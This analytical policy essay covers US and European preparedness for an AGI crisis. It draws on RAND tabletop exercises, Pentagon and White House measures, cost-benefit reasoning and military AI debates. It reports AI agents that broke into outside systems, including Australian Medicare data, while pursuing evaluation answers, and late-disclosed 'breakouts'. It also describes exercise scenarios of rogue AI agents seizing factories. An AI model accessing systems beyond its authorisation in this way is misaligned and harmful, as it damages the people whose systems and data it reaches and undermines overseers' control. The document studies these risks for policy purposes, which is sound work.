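RAND has used simulated crises to try to find out what officials would need. In its Day After AGI exercises, ten to sixteen participants spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. They usually play the president's senior national-security advisers, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor, and need no preparation. An expert briefs them and they discuss what to recommend. Then they learn how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and discuss it again. Notetakers record what the group wanted to know and what it wished it had. Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios at the time of the first published report, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has since reported hundreds.

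*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. Participants first learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

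The groups struggled mainly because they did not know who or what had attacked. If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. They saw that the government could hardly do both, and a wrong guess could turn an accident into a war.

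Participants also did not know which machines the government could shut down or which infrastructure to disconnect first. One group realised that the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications they were using to coordinate a response. In every run, participants wanted faster ways to analyse and trace an AI-enabled attack, and they thought a channel to Beijing would be much more useful if it existed beforehand.

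*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached it and asks for government support. Participants needed to know whether the Chinese timetable and the company's claim were credible, and wanted the government to have people who could judge this. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action. Those more worried about the dangers of AI itself were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. A plan for this crisis would have to choose between these approaches, so deciding to have a plan would leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

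In some cases, exercise participants asked for measures that had little to do with AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural virus.

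European officials ran into similar trouble. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials. In the scenario, criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was.

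### How much a role-played crisis can show

An exercise cannot show that a crisis is likely, because its designers invent the crisis. Smith and colleagues chose a loss-of-control scenario because people often describe the possible harm as very large, while acknowledging that it is unclear how it would happen.

The lists of missing capabilities should also be treated with some caution. People who have just heard that machines are seizing factories, and have no budget limit, will ask for nearly everything. The Robot Insurgency runs did not test whether the listed capabilities would have helped. Smith and colleagues proposed further runs in which players would have some of these capabilities, such as being able to trace the attack quickly. Comparing those runs with the earlier ones would give a better idea of how much damage preparation could prevent.

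The groups also included fewer officials than the setting suggests. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group of twelve had a single current or former official and nine junior analysts. RAND invited people partly for their interest in AI, so most probably took AGI seriously before the exercise began. Donors to RAND's work in this area include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long funded research on the dangers of AI. RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings.

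The exercises are better at revealing conflicts between plans. One office might write a sensible plan for responding to a Chinese attack and another for responding to a rogue AI, without either noticing that the government could not begin both responses at once. Groups with no preparation ran into this problem within two hours. The finding that governments cannot check developers' claims is also fairly credible, since it recurred in different countries and participants could judge from experience what expertise governments have today.

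### The agent incidents of 2026

Real events have since provided some evidence that exercises cannot. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI entered outside computer systems without authorization, including those of the technology firm Hugging Face and several Australian government websites. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), an unreleased model obtained non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on 18 June while searching for answers in an evaluation. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address.

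The government therefore heard about the breach twelve weeks after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages, describes delays in Canberra as well. These delays support the proponents' point about time, and even suggest that they have been optimistic. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the president's advisers learn the cause of the attack within a week, whereas Australian officials did not learn of the breach for nearly three months. Two years earlier, Wasil and colleagues had proposed a hotline for such reports. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company's response was "not good enough" and that it would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

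The incidents are also evidence of how likely accidents are, but mainly small ones. They show that a company can fail to notice what its agents are doing, and that an agent with an ordinary goal will sometimes break into a system to achieve it. OpenAI said that its model had accessed no personal health records or sensitive data in Australia. Small accidents help predict large ones only where both have the same causes. Poor supervision of agents could contribute to both, but a catastrophe would also require an AI that could do lasting damage and withstand efforts to remove it.

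The incidents also don't show that AGI is near. Breaking into a computer is only one cognitive task, and programs with no general ability have managed it for decades. In 1988 the Morris worm, a student's program that used no AI, escaped its author's control and disrupted thousands of computers. Kwon called the Australian breaches "not super sophisticated". OpenAI has an interest in playing them down, but an agent with modest skill could cause such a breach if its developer contained it badly, while a more capable agent under better supervision might cause none. A rise in incidents can therefore reflect worse controls or more agents in use as easily as progress towards AGI.

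### The break-even test

A short calculation shows what the insurance argument requires. Let *p* be the probability of a major AI crisis during the period that the preparations cover, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of that loss that preparation would avert, and *c* the direct cost of preparing. If the crisis comes, preparation saves *rL*. On average it therefore saves *prL*, and it pays if

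p·r·L > c

which is the same as p > c/(rL).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the crisis would cost $1 trillion and that $50 million of preparation would avert 1% of this. Preparation would then save $10 billion in a crisis, so it would be worth the money if the probability of the crisis were above 0.5%. With $50 million, which is less than a hundredth of one percent of the American defence budget, a government could employ a hundred people at $250,000 a year each for two years. Proponents find the argument so persuasive because, in this example, preparation is worth the money even if the crisis is quite unlikely and 99% of the damage would still occur.

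The result depends on how long the spending lasts. Paying $50 million every year for thirteen years would raise the threshold to 6.5%, ignoring interest. That is well above the illustrative 2% chance of disaster by 2039, so an office that would be a bargain for two years might not be worth funding for thirteen.

So far the calculation assumes that preparing does no harm. Suppose instead that it raises the probability of the crisis by Δp, for instance because a rival mistakes the preparations for a race and speeds up its own work. Without preparation, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the crisis has a probability of p + Δp and causes a loss of (1 − r)L, and the government has also spent *c*. Preparation pays if

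pL > (p + Δp)(1 − r)L + c

which rearranges to

p > [c + Δp(1 − r)L] / (rL).

If Δp is 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss rises by $990 million, nearly twenty times the budget, and the threshold rises from 0.5% to about 10.4%. The effect depends heavily on how well the preparations work, as the table shows for the same $1 trillion loss and $50 million cost.

| Share of the loss averted | Probability needed if preparing does no harm | Probability needed if preparing adds 0.1 percentage points |
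|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | Never pays |
| 1% | 0.5% | 10.4% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 0.95% |

In the middle row, doubling the budget to $100 million would raise the higher threshold only from 10.4% to 10.9%. A side effect too small to measure matters far more than the size of the budget, so proponents who answer critics by pointing out how little planning costs tend not to persuade them.

A larger loss *L* makes the direct cost negligible, but the threshold still cannot fall below Δp(1 − r)/r, which is 9.9% in the example. If preparing makes a catastrophe likelier, the harm from that added risk also grows with the loss. As a rule of thumb, preparations that avert 1% of the loss are worthwhile only if they raise the probability of catastrophe by no more than about 1% of its original value. If that probability is 10%, they can add at most about 0.1 percentage points.

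Some preparations might also make a crisis less likely, such as protecting model weights from theft or setting up a channel to Beijing that could clear up a misunderstanding. In the example, cutting the probability by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $1 billion even if the preparations did not limit the damage. Δp could therefore be positive for some measures and negative for others, which a single verdict on "preparedness" would hide.

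Critics fear that preparation would cause some harms even without an AGI crisis. If planning for AGI left the Pentagon with too few engineers to fix a faulty targeting system, the resulting accident would count toward *c*, along with salaries and office space. A critic who expects such accidents may accept all of a proponent's other numbers and still estimate the cost of preparing at many times $50 million.

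### Guesses, far-fetched threats and false alarms

All the inputs are guesses, and *r* may be the worst of them, because nobody has shown how much of a crisis a plan or a committee would avert. Someone who wants a particular answer can easily choose numbers that produce it. Proponents can reply that the test only requires a judgement about whether the probability is above the threshold. That reply is strong when the threshold is 0.5%, since people who disagree widely about AGI might still agree that the risk is higher than that, but weak at 10.4%, where they would reach different answers. It is sensible to ask how each measure would reduce the damage and how a rival would find out about it and react, because officials can investigate those questions but cannot measure a change of 0.1 percentage points.

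A more basic objection is that the same reasoning would justify insuring against anything. If the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny probability makes it worth paying to prevent, and a government could spend its whole budget on defenses against alien invasion. Proponents need to show that AGI is different. They can point to companies that are openly trying to build it, forecasters who give it substantial odds, and agents that have already acted outside their instructions. They can also name specific measures that would limit the damage, such as backup systems for power and water, while nobody knows what would help against aliens. Counting side effects also limits this reasoning, because a larger imagined loss increases the expected harm from any measure that makes the loss more likely.

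Even so, a measure that passes the test may not be the best use of the money. With a 2% chance of the crisis and no side effects, the measure in the example costs $50 million and has an expected saving of $200 million. That is a good return, but disease surveillance or ordinary cyberdefence might offer a better one. Preparations that work against several threats at once do better in this comparison, which is part of the appeal of what RAND calls "no regret" investments and of the case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026).

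Proponents tend to leave out the harm that false alarms do. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu killed an American soldier, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The government stopped the vaccinations when some recipients developed a rare paralysing illness, and the episode damaged confidence in later vaccination campaigns. After September 11, the Department of Homeland Security published a colour-coded terrorist threat level that never fell to either of its two lowest settings. Many people stopped paying attention, and the department abandoned the system in 2011.

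AGI is prone to false alarms because there is no agreed way to recognise it and companies benefit from claiming to be close. A mistaken response could cost far more than the planning did. Adding a 10% chance that officials wrongly order a $1 billion shutdown to the example would triple the expected cost of preparing, to $150 million, and raise the threshold to 1.5%. Repeated false alarms could also make officials less willing to act on a correct warning.

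Proponents can answer that good preparation reduces false alarms. A government with its own experts can more easily dismiss a company's exaggerated claim, and one that has agreed on thresholds in advance is less likely to improvise in a panic. Wasil and colleagues recommend setting specific triggers for emergency plans, and the European officials wanted the same. A trigger could be an event that officials can verify, such as an agent copying itself to outside servers, so they would not have to decide whether a system counts as AGI. Early signs could prompt small steps, such as calling the company or convening experts, while a shutdown would require much stronger evidence. Governments can also do most of this planning without announcing that AGI is imminent, so they would lose less credibility if it did not arrive.

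## What has the US government done, and what has it cost?

The clearest example of AGI planning in American law is the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the original bill in July 2025. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) would have required the Secretary of Defense to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by 1 April 2026. Congress put a version of this into the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The act dropped AGI from the committee's name but kept the April deadline. It also kept the co-chairs listed in Congress Docket's *S. 2604*, a summary of the bill: the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer.

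The new name describes the committee's job better. Section 1535, as AGORA reproduces it, requires the committee to write policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach or achieve AGI, so it would have work to do even if AGI were decades away. The final bill still did not define AGI, and DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition.

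### What the Steering Committee has to do

Section 1535 names thirteen officials. They are the two co-chairs, the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. Officials this senior can redirect money and change orders. The list omits the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, whose office drafts defence strategy and deals with foreign militaries. The Secretary can add that office and has good reason to, because participants in RAND's exercises wanted a channel to Beijing in place before a crisis.

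The committee has four planning tasks. It must write the policy on advanced systems and forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from today's leading models and AI agents to neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate nerve cells. It must also assess how advanced AI would affect the Pentagon's networks and the commanders who rely on them. Finally, it must produce a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with guardrails that preserve appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical" and ways for people to override the systems. The strategy must include measurable goals and estimates of the money, staff and infrastructure the department will need.

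The committee's remaining duties are to assess where adversaries' military AI is heading, including any pursuit of AGI, and to develop options for defending against it. The assessment could supply some of the evidence about China's aims that the US–China commission's report lacked.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 3 March 2026 to suggest six areas of focus, all about China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He asked how Chinese officials and scientists think about AGI and how well the Pentagon can predict before their release what Chinese models will do. He also asked whether AI that improves AI could give one side a lasting lead, and how the United States would detect a secret Chinese data centre.

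Banks made the insurance argument that, because nobody knows whether progress will be fast or slow, it is wise to prepare for a variety of possibilities. But none of his six areas covers what the Pentagon would do if an American company lost control of its system. A committee that followed his list closely would learn much more about one rival than about the accidents that have already happened.

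### The risk that it does nothing

Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, calculate that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. They worry that busy committee members will send subordinates with less authority, who will draft something that satisfies Congress and put off the harder disagreements. The Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems, but others have mainly served to show Congress that the department was taking an interest.

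By 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline for setting up the Steering Committee, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public material indicating whether it existed. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation, so the lack of public material is weak evidence that it had not been set up, but it does make the committee hard to supervise. By contrast, Section 1533 of the same act requires the team that will assess the Pentagon's existing AI models to brief Congress within 30 days of major milestones. Banks had asked for a staff-level briefing on the Steering Committee within 60 days of his letter, but the Pentagon can put off a senator's request more easily than a statutory duty.

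Such a committee costs little, but the money is wasted if nobody acts on its report. Suppose that ten staff spend six months on the report, at $250,000 a year each, for a total of $1.25 million. Using the earlier illustrative figures of a 2% chance of a crisis costing $1 trillion, the expected loss is $20 billion. The committee would repay its cost if it reduced that loss by one part in 16,000.

More realistically, the committee might have a one-in-ten chance of producing a plan that averted 0.1% of the loss. It would then save $2 million on average, slightly more than its cost. A committee with its own staff might cost $10 million and have an even chance of averting 1%, which would save $100 million on average. These numbers are invented, but they show how spending too little on a hedge can lose more than it saves if the extra money is what gets a plan written and used.

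An ineffective committee could also do some harm by persuading legislators that somebody is dealing with the problem. After receiving its report, they might not press for a Pentagon plan, even if the Pentagon has none.

The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified portion of the report, so the public will be able to judge part of the result. A useful report would name the office that takes charge when a company reports a runaway system and give a budget for whatever that office lacks. Another set of principles for responsible adoption would be much less useful, since the Pentagon has had one since 2020.

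The committee then has eleven months left before it expires on 31 December 2027, with nothing more to deliver. Basumallik and colleagues think this period could matter more than the drafting, because members could use it to put the findings into practice, though they expect Congress would have to push for this. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the report will reach a changed Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs who have promised to investigate AI companies, chip sales, data centres and surveillance. They may welcome a report on AGI or have no time for it.

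### Attempts to go further in the 2027 defence bill

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a much more substantial body. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. Its staff would run exercises, write response plans for the crises the exercises revealed, and look for gaps in the Pentagon's legal authority. A separate cell of analysts would track Chinese progress and produce classified assessments at least once a year.

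Harrigan tried to avoid several of the Steering Committee's weaknesses. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate-level education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and staff could spend 90 days or more working at AI companies to keep their knowledge current. The Pentagon would have to report to Congress every year against measurable benchmarks. His amendment also defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across many domains, including cyberattack, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction and self-improvement. The Pentagon would define tiers of AGI to guide intelligence collection and procurement. These tiers could be the triggers for emergency plans that Wasil and colleagues recommended.

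Another proposed duty of the office is to assess the value of a centralised, highly secure Pentagon-led project to develop AGI, including its size, location, staffing and chain of command. The study would be cheap, and it might conclude that the project was a bad idea. But the Pentagon would be judging a project that would bring it money and authority. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by giving the study to another body.

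Filing an amendment with the Rules Committee does not guarantee a vote, and the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 has moved slowly. The House passed its version on 22 July. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, that version includes a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. Such a programme would be useful whether or not AGI arrives.

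The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version in June. It focused more on adopting AI and included a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. In July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill in a dispute over military action against Iran and the size of the budget. In mid-November, Senator Tim Kaine told reporters that he expected the policy bill and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. At the start of December, members of both parties were still pressing to add restrictions on chip exports to China, so Congress had not yet decided whether the Steering Committee would get any help.

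### The White House accord

The executive branch has relied on voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, after the summer's disclosures about runaway agents, the leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the companies committed to "four layers of controls and audits" to check that their models act as intended. These include the company's own evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by the board of directors. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

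President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". The accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, so a company that skipped an audit would break its promise but not necessarily the law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive consumers, and it might have a case against one that advertised audits it never commissioned. Its case would be much weaker against a company that commissioned a superficial audit and described it accurately.

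The accord has attractions as a hedge. It costs the government very little, since the companies presumably pay the auditors, and checking whether models behave as intended is worthwhile even if AGI never comes. But the accord is voluntary, and companies have the most reason to abandon it when complying would cost them the most. For example, a company that discovers a serious fault just before releasing its most valuable model has a strong incentive to interpret its promise loosely.

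Audits also help officials only if the findings reach them. If an auditor reports only to a company's board, the government depends on the developer's word as much as the European officials did in their exercises. Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office and now helps lead the government's work on AI, has acknowledged the problem. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that auditors could report to boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. The accord does not appear to give officials any new power to do so.

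### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force, on 4 October. Despite its name, it covers AI in general. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. His three vice chairs are Kupor, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the outside participants are David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's previous AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Michael's Pentagon post also gives him a seat on the Steering Committee, so he should know what both groups are doing.

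The Force held its first meeting on 15 October and gave itself a term of 120 days. Counted from that meeting, it ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the Steering Committee's report is due. Press accounts of its charter describe a broad review of risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, along with biosecurity, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation. The Force must report to Trump on these within its term.

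The Force's remit leaves some doubt about how far it can go. Its charter reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around their safeguards. But officials expect industry to keep the main role in managing risk, and they want recommendations that work under existing legal powers, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. A general duty to report would probably need an act of Congress. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* notes that the White House account of the first meeting doesn't mention any discussion of new laws or rules.

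At that meeting, Michael took charge of a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure and Ferguson one on law enforcement. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, lead a working group on carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Sacks is to lead a study of risks by the president's science advisers, who will look at cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The last comes closest to the loss-of-control problem that worries proponents of AGI preparedness. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate prosecutions and work with the Force, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains.

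Michael's committee has the most practical job. Besides the Medicare breach in Australia, American companies have disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, some only after independent researchers found them. The Force has told AI companies to report incidents, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". When members met on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for such reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. They also discussed how to let banks, power companies and similar businesses report attacks without fear of being sued. If these standards cut the delay from weeks to days, they would be valuable even against agents of modest ability.

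The public has seen the Force's work mainly through White House summaries and interviews with its leaders. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that it had no durable strategy backed by Congress. Durability is a particular problem for a body meant to prepare for AGI, because on almost every forecast described earlier, the Force's 120 days would end before AGI arrived. On many of them, the Steering Committee would have expired too. Trump can extend the Force or transfer its functions to an agency. Unless someone does the same for the committee, its plans may be out of date and its members in other jobs by the time anyone needs them.

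### What preparedness costs

The government's spending on preparing for AGI is hard to measure because much of the cost is the time of officials whose salaries appear in other budgets. Section 1535 provides no money. Harrigan's amendment, which would involve hiring specialists and running a classified research programme, does not specify an amount. No figure is readily available for the Super Intelligence Force, though most of its members were already on the federal payroll.

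The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests advanced models for security risks, is the closest thing to a preparedness body with its own funding. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. That amount shows roughly the scale at which Congress began, but it is a poor guide to the office's present budget, and even then most of the work concerned models that already existed.

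Military adoption of AI involves much larger sums. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal year 2025 and $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026. The second figure includes drones and other vehicles as well as the software that guides them, so the two do not show how fast spending on AI grew. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* quotes Hegseth telling senators in 2026 that the Pentagon was "AI-first with everything we do". For fiscal year 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for the department's military functions, a total that does not separate AI from other spending.

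| Item | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Steering Committee | No dedicated funding | Officials' time and existing staff |
| AGI Preparedness Initiative (proposed) | No sum named | Exercises, plans, analysts and countermeasures |
| AI Safety Institute, fiscal year 2024 | Up to $10 million | Testing and standards, mostly for existing models |
| Pentagon AI, fiscal year 2025 request | $1.8 billion | Development and use of military AI |
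| Pentagon autonomy, fiscal year 2026 request | $13.4 billion | Autonomous systems, including vehicles |

The Pentagon's AI request for 2025 was 180 times what Congress had allowed the institute a year earlier. Planning normally costs much less than buying equipment, so this gap does not show that the government spends too little on preparedness. The figures also leave out classified work, and they are too old and too few for a precise comparison, but they make it unlikely that AGI planning has taken much money from the military AI already in use. If planning has a serious drawback, it is more likely to be the attention it takes from officials. Four two-hour meetings would take a combined 104 hours from the thirteen officials named in section 1535, before any reading or staff work. Several of those officials also decide how the armed forces buy, test and use AI.

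## Does planning for AGI take attention from the military AI already in use?

Planning for AGI would most plausibly take attention from existing military AI where the same officials handle both, because their time is limited. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who co-chair the Steering Committee, also have duties under the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the vice chairman is one of three officials who normally must approve such a weapon before formal development, and one of three who must approve it again before troops use it. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

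Critics who think AGI distracts the Pentagon disagree about what it should do instead. Some want it to adopt today's AI faster and think pursuing AGI gets in the way. Others think it already adopts AI too fast because talk of a race has made officials careless about safety.

### The complaint that AGI slows adoption

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who served in the Pentagon under President Biden, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at CSET, argued for faster AI adoption in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2025. They say countries gain from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the economy, which takes decades and rarely leaves one winner. For example, Nikolaus Otto built his combustion engine in Germany in 1876, but the most prominent early carmaker was Ford, an American company that succeeded through better production. Horowitz and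 Kahn think China understands this better than the United States does.

Horowitz and Kahn want Washington to train public employees to use AI, modernise its computers and data, and spend billions of dollars on procurement, especially for the Pentagon. Many of the uses they have in mind are mundane, such as predicting when equipment will need repair or handling acquisition paperwork. The training would also cover automation bias, the tendency to overestimate an automated system's accuracy.

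Horowitz and Kahn oppose pursuing AGI at the expense of adopting present AI, but they do not ask officials to stop thinking about AGI. They point out that some of the best policies for present AI, such as funding research and expanding the power supply, would also bring more advanced systems sooner. Their objection is strong against a crash programme, which would compete with ordinary military projects for chips and money, but weak against a committee that meets every three months. They mention Senator Rounds's bill for an AGI committee as a sign of Washington's fixation, but they do not show that it would slow the purchase of any maintenance software.

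The problems they blame for failed adoption have little to do with AGI, and agencies would face them even if no one were planning for it. They cite estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88% of pilot projects never reach production. They attribute such failures to the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems and to products that do not suit the problem. In government, they also blame slow procedures and decades of separately kept data.

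Some of what Horowitz and Kahn wrote about the models is now out of date. They listed weaknesses that they thought had persisted since 2022, including shallow reasoning, brittle generalisation, poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning. The claim about reasoning is the most outdated, because the best models now complete most of METR's three-hour software tasks, which involve many interdependent steps. Their description of progress as gradual also looks doubtful, given the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic from October 2025, the month after the essay appeared. Their criticism that models cannot keep learning may still hold, because METR's software tasks do not test whether a model can learn from months of experience.

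The case for adoption, however, holds even if the models are strong. If models improve quickly, an army that takes three years to install one will always be using an obsolete model. Rapid progress therefore strengthens Horowitz and Kahn's advice about procurement and training, though it also weakens their reasons for calling AGI a myth.

### The complaint that race talk lowers safety standards

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race and of threats to human survival has weakened the standards for military AI. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

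They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later worked on commercial nuclear power. Starr held that engineers can estimate how often a dangerous machine will kill people, but society has to decide how many deaths to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought was close to the risk people accept in daily life. Once a limit is set, engineers can test designs against it and reject those that fail.

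Khlaaf and Myers West argue that governments have not agreed on limits of this kind for AI, and that companies and AI safety organisations have used their own judgements instead. They also accuse AI developers of adopting terms from safety engineering while changing their meaning. In engineering, for example, a safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A developer may learn something useful by testing a general-purpose model against a list of harmful requests, but such tests do not show that the model can safely help to choose targets.

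They also reject the idea that an AI system is safe enough once it makes no more mistakes than a person, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Suppose an analyst and a model each misidentify one vehicle in a hundred. The analyst's errors may be scattered among blurred images, and a colleague will catch some of them. The model might misidentify every vehicle with a certain kind of roof rack, and every unit using it would make the same mistake at the same time.

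Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 fits their argument well. Lawfare quotes him as writing that military AI would be a race, that "speed wins", and that the Pentagon had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" is a term from research on advanced AI, and Hegseth used "imperfect alignment" to describe a fault that the armed forces should tolerate. A safety engineer would ask how imperfect the alignment could be before a commander had to switch the system off. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the strategy also redefined the Pentagon's approach to "Responsible AI", and the Pentagon is now to use models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

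But Hegseth was writing about a race in military AI, and his reasoning would be the same if AGI were impossible. Calls to win an AI race don't have to involve AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, addressed to Trump in January 2025. Its slogan, "America Must Win the AI War", would suit a company selling software for existing weapons. People who fear that AI could threaten human survival more often ask governments to slow down, as the safety researchers who attacked the US–China commission's proposal did. Khlaaf and Myers West have good grounds for blaming the race, but weaker grounds for blaming concern about the distant future, at least for this memo.

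### What the Pentagon already uses

"Military AI" is nearly as loose a term as AGI. The Pentagon had 378 AI use cases in February 2026, by its own count. Those that GAO examined ranged from target-recognition software to agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Nathan Wood and colleagues argue that the word "AI" hides the distinct risks of different systems, and that a criticism of one system often does not apply to another. They want people to name the system they mean.

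Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI project, shows why this helps. It began in 2017 and finds and labels objects in images and video, so that analysts know where to look. It can miss a missile launcher or label a bus as one. Testers can measure both errors by running the software on images whose contents they know. They also need to test it on images with snow or smoke, and on images from countries not covered in its training.

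A language model that summarises intelligence or suggests courses of action is harder to test. It can produce a fluent account of a meeting that never happened, and a battle plan has no fixed set of right answers. With an agent, testers also have to check what the system does, since it might delete a file or send an order to the wrong unit.

Automation bias can make any of these errors worse. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had mistaken the aircraft for incoming missiles, and the crews had very little time to question it. The Patriot did not use modern machine learning, so better models will not necessarily remove the problem. A more accurate system might even make it worse, because operators who have seen it be right many times will be slower to doubt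 it. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026) that service members need to understand a system's limits well enough to recognise when not to delegate a decision to it.

Autonomous weapons leave less room for a person to catch a mistake, because they can select and attack a target without further instructions. The Pentagon's policy on them, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, this does not require a person to control the weapon by hand. A commander can study the situation, decide to launch the weapon and then let it operate by itself. That judgement is useful only if the commander knows how the weapon will behave, which depends on how thoroughly it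 has been tested.

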